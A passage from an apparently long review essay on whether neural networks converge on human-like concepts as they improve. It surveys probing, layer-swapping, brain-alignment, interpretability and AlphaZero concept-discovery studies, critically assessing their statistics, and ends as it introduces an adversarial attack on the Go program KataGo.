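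The next experiment looked for information that models share. The researchers trained a linear probe on one model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used the probe to make the same prediction for another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models share some information about correctness, but not much.

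To find out whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the directions the probe relied on and checked how many answers changed. Only 1.5% of the answers changed in a test on the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test, on 224 problems that at least 10 models had solved, 5.5% changed.

The paper concludes that models encode whether they will answer correctly but don't use that information. That may be right, but it is an odd signal to test. A student who feels unsure about a question may give the same answer as one who feels confident, and removing the feeling wouldn't change either answer. By contrast, the squares on Othello-GPT's internal board determine which moves are legal, and changing one changed the predicted moves. Finding that models make little use of one weakly shared signal doesn't show that they ignore everything they share.

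The paper also finds that similarity is high (0.875) in layers before a model's correctness becomes predictable and low (0.274) in the layers after. If so, networks encode a question similarly but differ in how they answer it. However, the paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### World models that exchange layers

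A more direct test of shared use is to join half of one network to half of another and see if the result works. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions, such as steering around a wall. The networks learn the same environment but see it through different, fixed vision models, much like Alice and Bob with the nine tiles.

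The networks started out less alike than the vision models that provided their input, then generally became more alike over ten rounds of training, so their similarity did not come only from the vision models. Training for up to 50 rounds did not steadily increase it further. Networks that used ResNet, an older type of vision model with a different architecture, stayed dissimilar throughout. Poor performance may be part of the reason, since the ResNet version was the worst planner in most environments. But in a simple maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than some versions that were very similar to the reference network.

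Li and colleagues then took the first three layers of one network and the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to connect them. These are the success rates:

| First half | Second half | Simple maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
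| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The names refer to the vision models. In the maze, every combination worked reasonably well, which is good evidence that the halves share information in a form that a small adapter can translate. In the harder environment, combinations that began with MAE almost always failed.

Li and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to MAE's weaker planning, and say that an adapter can't supply missing information. But the intact MAE network succeeded 56% of the time in that environment. Its second half gets its information from its first half, so the first half must have contained enough for that success rate. The adapter failed to put that information into a form the other network could use. (Small translation errors may also have built up, because the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input.) This is an example of a concept that could be recoverable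 and used in one system but hard to carry over to another.

### What the trend licenses

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that no similarity score can show what a network represents. It draws on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose some internal state occurs whenever a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in bad light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in bad light". Its correlation with the world can't settle which. Two networks could have exactly the same state and make exactly the same mistakes, and a similarity score of 1 still wouldn't show which of the two the state represents.

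Landau and Keren follow philosophers who tie meaning to function, and propose looking at what the rest of the system does with the state and what counts as success. They argue against the claim that networks are converging on reality itself. Whether or not that claim is true, overseers need to know which inputs set off a "harm" detector and what the system does as a result, which requires tests of use and robustness.

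Given these limits, the measurements support the modest prediction that networks trained in roughly today's way will probably continue to share broad categories with each other, especially for things common in their training data. Even this goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the corrected results of Gröger and colleagues and of You and colleagues come from language models from 2022 and 2023, and the rise had levelled off when Koepke and colleagues tried newer ones.

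Except for colour, these experiments did not measure how people group the inputs. Networks could become more similar to each other while becoming less similar to people, as the models that surpassed human skill did in the earlier example about hotter objects. Similarity between networks therefore doesn't show whether real networks stay human-like once they outperform people.

Extending the trend to general superhuman systems also assumes that the causes of the trend will still be present. Shared architecture is probably one cause, as the ResNet results suggest, and overlap in training data may be another. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments would lack that overlap.

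Finally, the test inputs would have to reveal the differences that matter. Wikipedia pictures and captions contain things that people photograph and describe. A superhuman system that grouped those pictures much as current models do would score high, even if it had very strange concepts for things that no human has put in a caption.

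## Whether networks stay human-like as they pass human performance

To test directly whether networks stay human-like, researchers measure how closely many networks of different ability resemble humans in some respect, then plot the resemblance against performance. The line should rise and then level off if any good learner ends up with human concepts, but turn downwards, presumably somewhere near human performance, if learners move away from human concepts as they improve.

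### Olah's curve

For a talk around 2017, Chris Olah sketched a graph of how easily people can interpret models as the models get stronger. Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because, on Olah's theory, they can't express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. Interpretability then recovers until around human level, and falls again as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger thinks this final fall may only reflect the limits of an unaided human overseer.

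Olah has since said that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. In a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post named after the dip in the curve, he called it a vague idea that may or may not be true. He based it on informal observations. A network with no hidden layer that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand. AlexNet, an early image classifier, is easier than the single-hidden-layer network, and its successor InceptionV1 is easier still. None of these models was better than people at recognizing photographs, so the observations support the dip and the recovery but not the final fall.

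Even the dip could have other causes, according to Olah. Weak models may overfit, memorizing peculiarities of their training data, which seems to make features harder to interpret. They may also rely more on superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Overfitting could make superposition worse, because detectors for very specific cases are rarely active and can easily share neurons. The pattern may also be limited to vision models, or just to the ones he studied. He suspects a mixture of causes.

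Neel Nanda, who found the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT, objects that the curve is wrong for language. Tiny image models are hard to interpret, but single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that large language models may not have crossed the valley yet. That's possible, but the curve fits almost any observation if nobody can say where the valley is. One commenter suggested plotting the total amount of capability that people can understand, instead of the fraction. A tiny transformer would score low on that measure because it can do so little, even though people can understand nearly all of it.

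### Which parts of a picture matter

The best-known evidence of a turn comes from Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) at Brown University. Their paper, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The human data came from games in which a player revealed parts of a picture until a partner could identify it. Averaging the players' choices gives a map of the parts that people find useful. For each network, the researchers made a second map by calculating how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's answer. They correlated the two maps, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people.

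The most human-like network, DenseNet121, scored 38% for human-likeness, and more accurate networks scored lower. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of pictures correctly but scored 22% for human-likeness, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People picked out animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the background.

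This looks more like a difference in strategy than in concepts. A network that recognizes a shovel partly from the soil around it may still distinguish shovels from other things much as people do, though it would fail the test of robustness if the shovel were shown away from soil. Fel and colleagues think the accurate networks may owe their scores to shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors, rather than to better vision than people have.

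Measurement is also a problem, because a pixel's influence on a network's answer isn't quite the same as its usefulness to a person. As a control, the researchers compared each human map with the average of all of them, which is roughly a blob in the middle of the picture. Only half of the 84 networks resembled people more closely than the blob did, so the decline from 38% to 22% began from a low starting point.

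Fel and colleagues restored the match by adding a training penalty for using different parts of a picture than people do, a method they call the neural harmonizer. For one vision transformer, the score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. A higher score is expected when a network is both trained and tested on human maps. But harmonized networks also became more human-like in a separate experiment they weren't trained for, in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. So a network can reach this level of accuracy, at least, without relying on different parts of a picture than people do.

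### Monkey neurons

Another way to measure likeness is to test how well a network's internal numbers predict the activity of real neurons. Researchers show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, fit a linear model that predicts each neuron's response from those numbers, and test it on new pictures. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) did this for 135 networks, using recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to objects. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses less well.

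*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to several hundred networks. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and 4 exceeded it. EVA-02, one of the superhuman networks, predicted the responses of monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, the fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, then declined as accuracy rose further.

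This is the closest thing to Olah's curve in real data, but the decline starts too early and doesn't seem to be caused by networks passing human accuracy. Fewer than a third of the networks had reached human accuracy, and a network at 70% is well below it. In the example about hotter objects, agreement with people fell only after the models began to answer correctly where people were wrong, which can't explain a decline that starts so far below human level. Each of the three comparisons in the 2025 paper also has a different network at its turning point.

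The 2023 recordings are also a narrow sample, with 95 neurons and 14 pictures for each monkey. The electrodes were in areas that respond especially to faces, although the neurons also responded to other objects.

Still, training on human maps helped here too. Harmonized networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did, even though they were trained without monkey data. An artefact of the feature maps alone would be unlikely to carry over to neurons in another species, so this is good evidence that the accurate networks had drifted away from a strategy that primates share. The 2025 paper concludes that networks can still learn human-like vision, but that more internet data alone won't produce it.

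### Human brain scans

Two large comparisons with humans suggest the opposite. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) covers 594 vision models and 36 language models, and finds that better models match human brain recordings more closely. For vision models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and brain alignment is 0.53. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) finds that better-performing vision models are more similar to the human visual cortex and to each other.

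These results conflict less with the monkey data than they seem to, because the correlation across all networks can be high even if alignment falls among the most accurate ones. Suppose brain alignment rises steadily from 10 to 50 as accuracy goes from 30% to 70%, then falls to 45 at 80% accuracy and 40 at 90%. With one network at each 10-point step in accuracy, the correlation is still 0.86. The measurements also differ. A brain scan averages over many neurons, so it might detect the broad categories that networks share with people and miss the finer features on which they differ.

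It's also unclear how much we can learn about the best networks from any of these scores. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who watched short video clips. Models with very different designs and training had nearly the same scores. When the researchers used a linear model to predict brain activity, as in the monkey studies, the best networks predicted one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. That doesn't make those networks more human than people, so the score has probably reached its ceiling.

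Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some other regions closely and others hardly at all, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. A network layer that corresponds to a region should show the same pattern of resemblances, but even top-ranked models often failed this test. A network can thus score high on the usual test and still be organized rather differently from the visual cortex, and small changes in that score among the best networks don't mean much.

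### Judgements of similarity

Concepts matter more directly when people decide what belongs together. In the THINGS dataset, participants saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of such disagreements, no model can match more than about 67% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

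Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, had networks make the same choices by picking the two pictures with the most similar representations. Human-likeness barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy (0.099). Networks with different architectures but the same training objective were about equally human-like, even when their ImageNet accuracies differed a lot. The objective and the training data mattered much more. Networks trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied sets of pictures, matched people better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

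Some of the mismatch between networks and humans comes from how networks weigh features, and the features themselves may be shared. Suppose two observers must pick the odd one out from a grey cat, a brown dog and a silver-grey candelabra, and they consider only whether each is an animal and whether it is grey. If the first gives greyness twice as much weight as being an animal, it picks the dog, because the cat and the candelabra are closest. The second has the weights reversed and picks the candelabra. Both have the same two concepts, and changing the weight of one feature is enough to make their answers agree.

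Muttenthaler and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They fitted a linear map to human choices for some pictures. The map substantially improved the match with people on new pictures and on two other sets of similarity judgements collected with a different task. This suggests that much of the information people use was already readable in the networks, though the networks weighted it differently. The networks captured concepts related to food and animals well, but those related to sport or royalty poorly.

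The trend is more favourable in learning tasks. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) asked people to give each picture to one of two dinosaurs, whose tastes depended on a hidden property, such as how metallic the pictured object was. In a second task, people chose whichever of two pictures had the higher reward. The researchers gave the representations of 86 networks to a simple linear learner and used its output to predict people's choices. Larger vision networks predicted the choices better (a rank correlation of 0.48), and so did networks trained on more pictures (0.52).

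Part of this agreement could come from getting the task right, since people were usually right too. But in the dinosaur task, 16 of the networks predicted people's choices better than the features the researchers had used to define the correct answers, so these networks must have captured something about human mistakes as well. Nearly all 16 were versions of CLIP, a type of network trained to match pictures with captions.

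Training on human data had less effect here than in the other experiments. Demircan and colleagues tested three sets of networks that researchers had made more human-like, including harmonized ones, and found that they didn't consistently predict people's choices better than the originals. Training a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do evidently doesn't make it human-like in every other way.

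Recent models that handle both pictures and text show a trend like the one in the learning task. According to *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), larger models start out closer to human similarity judgements. After extra training on those judgements, models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters all scored between 56 and 57, so a small model could catch up with a large one when it had direct human data. That range probably isn't a natural limit, because the training used only about 2% of the available judgements and reduced each one to a single reason.

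### Whether people can understand the features

Olah's curve was about interpretability, which two studies measured with human participants. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that strongly or weakly activate a unit in a network, and asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine models. People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was at the top of Olah's informal ranking. The recovery Olah noticed seems to have stopped with that network, long before networks reached human accuracy.

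That comparison had a flaw. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task for two of the models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures that give almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for the other, presumably because they could rule out an answer from the weakly activating examples. The order of the two models reverses when they are measured against these baselines.

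Colin and colleagues designed tests without this shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then showed people where each feature was active in nine pictures. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture or described it in words. A click score of 50 is chance level, and the last column shows how similar participants' descriptions were to each other.

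| Network | What it learned from | Click score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets for general use. All of them were less interpretable than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. A more mundane explanation is that the first two networks learned from categories that people had chosen, so their features were more likely to make sense to people. Of those two, the larger network was more interpretable.

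The paper reports that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six networks are too few to establish this. With that number, a rank correlation needs to be around 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy, both in classifying pictures and in dividing them into objects, were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the study could easily have missed a real decline. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automated measures instead and finds that, among convolutional networks, the smaller and weaker ones are usually less interpretable.

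The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a feature's activity was. People understand a feature that responds to a wheel more easily than one that responds weakly to most of a street. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, is among the most capable of the six and much more interpretable than DINOv2. Developers may therefore be able to improve interpretability by changing the training objective, without using human judgements.

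### Language models and readers

People slow down at words they don't expect, so the probability a language model assigns to each word should predict how long readers spend on it. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, tested this on several families of models. Within each family, the larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times.

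Names account for much of the error. After "J. Robert", a large model might give "Oppenheimer" a probability of one half, which is 1 bit of surprise. A reader who half remembers the physicist might behave as if the probability were one in a thousand, or 10 bits. The model then predicts fast reading where people slow down. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorize sequences from their training data. In later work with Shisen Yue, they attribute the trend to rare words, which large models predict too well. Oh and Schuler also found that most models match readers best after about two billion words and word fragments of training, very little by current standards.

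Here networks do seem to become less human-like as they get better at a task on which even small models probably outperform people. But the measure only tests what a model expects, not the concepts behind the expectation. Someone who has read every biography of Oppenheimer will be less surprised by his name than other people, but will still mean the same thing by "physicist". Stopping training early restores the match with people by leaving the model knowing less, so the divergence looks like a difference in knowledge rather than in concepts.

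López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies based on brain scans and concluded that larger and more capable language models generally align better with brain activity. In one study they cite, prediction of brain activity improved by about the same amount with each doubling of model size.

Not all of this rise reflects what the models have learned. Width can also inflate the scores, because a linear model with more numbers to work with usually fits brain data better. When another study in the review corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. A further study found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already align with the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. With more training, models keep getting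 better at prediction without getting closer to the brain.

Attempts to improve the match between models and human brains through training have had mixed results. One study of 25 models found that instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow instructions after their initial training, raised brain alignment by 6% on average. Another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Neither training on moral reasoning nor training directly on brain recordings consistently improved brain alignment.

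### More than one kind of capability

All these plots put performance on a single axis. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence can't be measured that way. They describe it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and think any weighting of those goals and environments would be arbitrary. Suppose people score 100 on both chess and conversation, and a machine scores 150 on chess and 50 on conversation. The machine's overall score is 125 if chess counts three times as much as conversation, but 75 if the weights are swapped. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with surprising errors even where it excels.

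This undermines an assumption behind Olah's curve, that models near human level should have roughly human concepts. A machine can reach a human's total score without ever having a human's pattern of strengths, so it may go from weak to superhuman without thinking much like a person at any stage.

The objection has limits. Linsley and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that networks improve on nearly all benchmarks as developers add parameters and data, so a single axis has described past progress fairly well. It is also still possible to define a general superhuman system, because a system that beats the best humans in nearly every domain is superhuman however one weighs the domains. But developers could build such a system in many ways, which may not all have the same effect on its concepts.

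Whether vision networks become more human-like as they improve depends on how they are improved. Among networks that differ mainly in architecture, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were almost no more human-like in their similarity judgements. Training on larger and more varied data did make these judgements more human-like, and the neural harmonizer made networks both more accurate and more human-like in how they recognize objects. Extrapolating to superhuman systems therefore requires knowing how developers will make them superhuman.

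## Superhuman chess and Go programs

Only a few of the vision networks in those comparisons outperformed people, so the comparisons are weak evidence about systems far above human level. The best chess and Go programs play much better than any human. Although their abilities are narrow, researchers can look for human concepts inside them without extrapolating from weaker systems.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is especially useful for testing whether AI shares human concepts because it learned chess by starting from the rules and playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes it as an ideal independent test for this reason. Vision networks, by contrast, learn from photographs that people took and often from labels that people wrote, so any human concepts in them may be copies. AlphaZero's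 programmers did decide how to present the board, with a separate set of inputs for each type of piece, but the input does not mark a king as unsafe or a queen as worth more than a pawn.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search program uses these outputs to explore continuations before AlphaZero moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines the network without the search. AlphaZero is superhuman when the network and search work together, so the paper covers only part of a superhuman system.

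The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each one. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one concept is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while "mobility" is a score for how freely the pieces can move. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with an evaluation formula written by people, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They trained a linear probe for each concept on each of the network's 20 layers, at many points during the network's training. Each layer has 16,384 numbers, and a penalty on the probe's weights limited it to a small fraction of them.

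The score for most of the probes was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² rose above 0.75 by the tenth layer once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. The probe's typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Probes also predicted fairly accurately whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

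Training made these concepts easier for probes to read. This is the relevant test because all of them can be recovered from the board itself. For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, and probes for random labels failed everywhere.

Most of the scores stayed low until about training step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of the outcome from human concepts alone. The number of pieces on each side and control of space began to matter by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after step 8,000 but became important only from about step 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the network's value for each type of piece was close to the one human players use.

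Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's co-authors, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from training step 16,000 misjudged the value of pieces, the version from step 32,000 had mostly fixed this, and later versions improved mainly in king safety. A human expert could therefore describe much of AlphaZero's progress in ordinary chess terms.

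AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from humans'. In the oldest recorded games, people nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, and over five centuries they came to use more first moves. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves as about equally good, then narrowed them down. Separate training runs also ended with different preferences. In one well-known opening, the network gave a particular reply a probability of 93% in one run and 6% in another, though human experts consider that reply and its main alternative equally good. Yet human concepts emerged in a very similar way when the researchers repeated the probing on a second run, so players can share concepts and still choose different moves.

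### Where the match breaks down

Some concepts were hard or impossible to read from the network, and a disproportionate number of them involved pawns. According to the longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the probes may be part of the reason. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over more of the network's numbers than a probe could use. A failed probe doesn't show that the concept is absent, as was also the case with black and white in Othello-GPT.

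The match with Stockfish's score for threats first improved and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's score for material (roughly, the total value of each side's pieces) also became harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. This resembles the rise and fall in Olah's curve. But Stockfish's formula is only a stand-in for human judgement, and AlphaZero plays better than the programs of Stockfish's generation. If AlphaZero learned to judge more accurately how serious a threat is, its judgements would match the formula less closely even if it shared the human concept of a threat. The later layers may also discard information once they have used it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

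In 12 extreme cases, the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score favoured White much more than the real score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues think this is because the two programs search differently. Stockfish's search follows a series of captures to its end, so its formula doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the series, so its network has to account for captures still to come. A probe can therefore show a disagreement between two systems when one does in its search what the other does when it evaluates a position.

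Much of the network remains unexplained. For many concepts, r² stopped rising by about the tenth layer, so the second half of the network must be choosing moves or computing things that weren't on the researchers' list. The researchers also split each layer's activity into recurring components without using human labels, and couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers.

Linear probes also don't show whether AlphaZero uses the concepts they detect. The best evidence that it does comes from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint by many of the same researchers. They found directions in the network's activations that correspond to strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles. When they pushed the activations along one of these directions, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The directions that best separated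 positions with the theme from positions without it also gave the largest improvements, which makes it less likely that an arbitrary push would have helped.

Later work has found similar results in other chess networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* cites a model that, like Othello-GPT, learned only from lists of moves but still represents the board and uses that representation in its calculations. The paper also cites evidence that Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, learned to look ahead within its network.

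### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that chess players already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to people.

They began with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search gives a sequence of moves that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations t moves into the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into a rejected one. The researchers looked for a vector v that solves

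minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. As written, v = 0 is a solution, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides. For example, suppose the network represented each position with only two numbers. In the preferred sequence they are (2, 5) and then (3, 5), and in the rejected one they are (1, 5) and then (1, 6). The vector (1, 0) works because the first number is always higher in the preferred sequence. Whatever that number measures could be the reason for AlphaZero's plan.

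A vector could also fit by coincidence. A layer has thousands of numbers, so many vectors will fit any one position. Schut and colleagues therefore put every candidate through two filters.

The first was teachability. They collected other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred sequence from rejected ones, and called these prototypes. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. With a small set of prototypes, students reached a level on these positions that takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

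The second filter tested whether a candidate was novel. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from games by grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' along 7,857. A candidate passed if, for any number of directions, combining that many from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than combining the same number from the grandmasters' games.

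A concept that passes this filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but people may still know it. For example, they may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because their opponents avoid the positions where it applies.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or accidents of a single position, so these figures don't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond us. But the filters would also have removed any concept that helps AlphaZero and can't be taught by example, which is the most worrying kind for anyone hoping to oversee such a system. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of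 AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not what share of them.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions according to the published paper. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers decided at random which puzzles came first, and never told the players what the concepts were. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous:

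| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing at least 8 rises among the 10 changes.

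Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2, and the changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, so the standard error across concepts can't be below 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence but much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would give.

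The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. All four players studied AlphaZero's moves for the concepts they were tested on. Nobody studied unrelated moves, or solved two sets of puzzles without studying any moves. The student networks did have a comparison, and random positions also helped them a little. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely with players this strong. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and describe the study as a proof of concept.

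The individual puzzles give a better idea of what the players may have learned. In one, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king less protected. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four after studying AlphaZero's moves.

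Another concept involved giving up a pawn for more space. The grandmaster who worked on it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later puzzle rejected the right move because Black seemed able to keep the extra pawn. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer.

Strong players already know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. They attribute this to the rules of thumb people learn, such as protecting the king early, which influence the ideas people consider in a given position. AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and active pieces, and it switches easily between the two sides of the board. It also plays as if its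 opponent will find the best reply, while a human may choose a slightly worse move that is safer or harder for another human to answer. People also get tired and run short of time, so they prefer quick wins.

On this account, much of the difference is in how AlphaZero weighs and combines concepts that people already have, as with the two observers who disagreed about the cat, the dog and the candelabra. That would make AlphaZero's knowledge easier to teach than a concept built on something people have never noticed. But the filters favoured teachable concepts, so the sample may make AlphaZero's knowledge seem more teachable than it is.

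Scoring the players by their moves is also an imperfect way to find out whether they understood a concept, because a grandmaster can find the right move by calculation without understanding the concept, or understand it and miscalculate. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person predicts whether the machine's concept is present in new positions.

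People also learn from these programs without access to their internals. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, with its 37th move in their second game, and Go players still discuss the move. Chess players have studied AlphaZero's games and noticed habits such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. But Schut and colleagues point out that people who study a program this way tend to interpret its play using the concepts they already have.

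### KataGo and the ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty spaces, known as eyes. Judging whether a group is alive is one of the most important skills in the game, and even casual players learn it.

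KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search. Its developer also helped it by adding a few hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones the opponent can capture in a particular forced sequence, and by training it to predict which player would own each point on the board.

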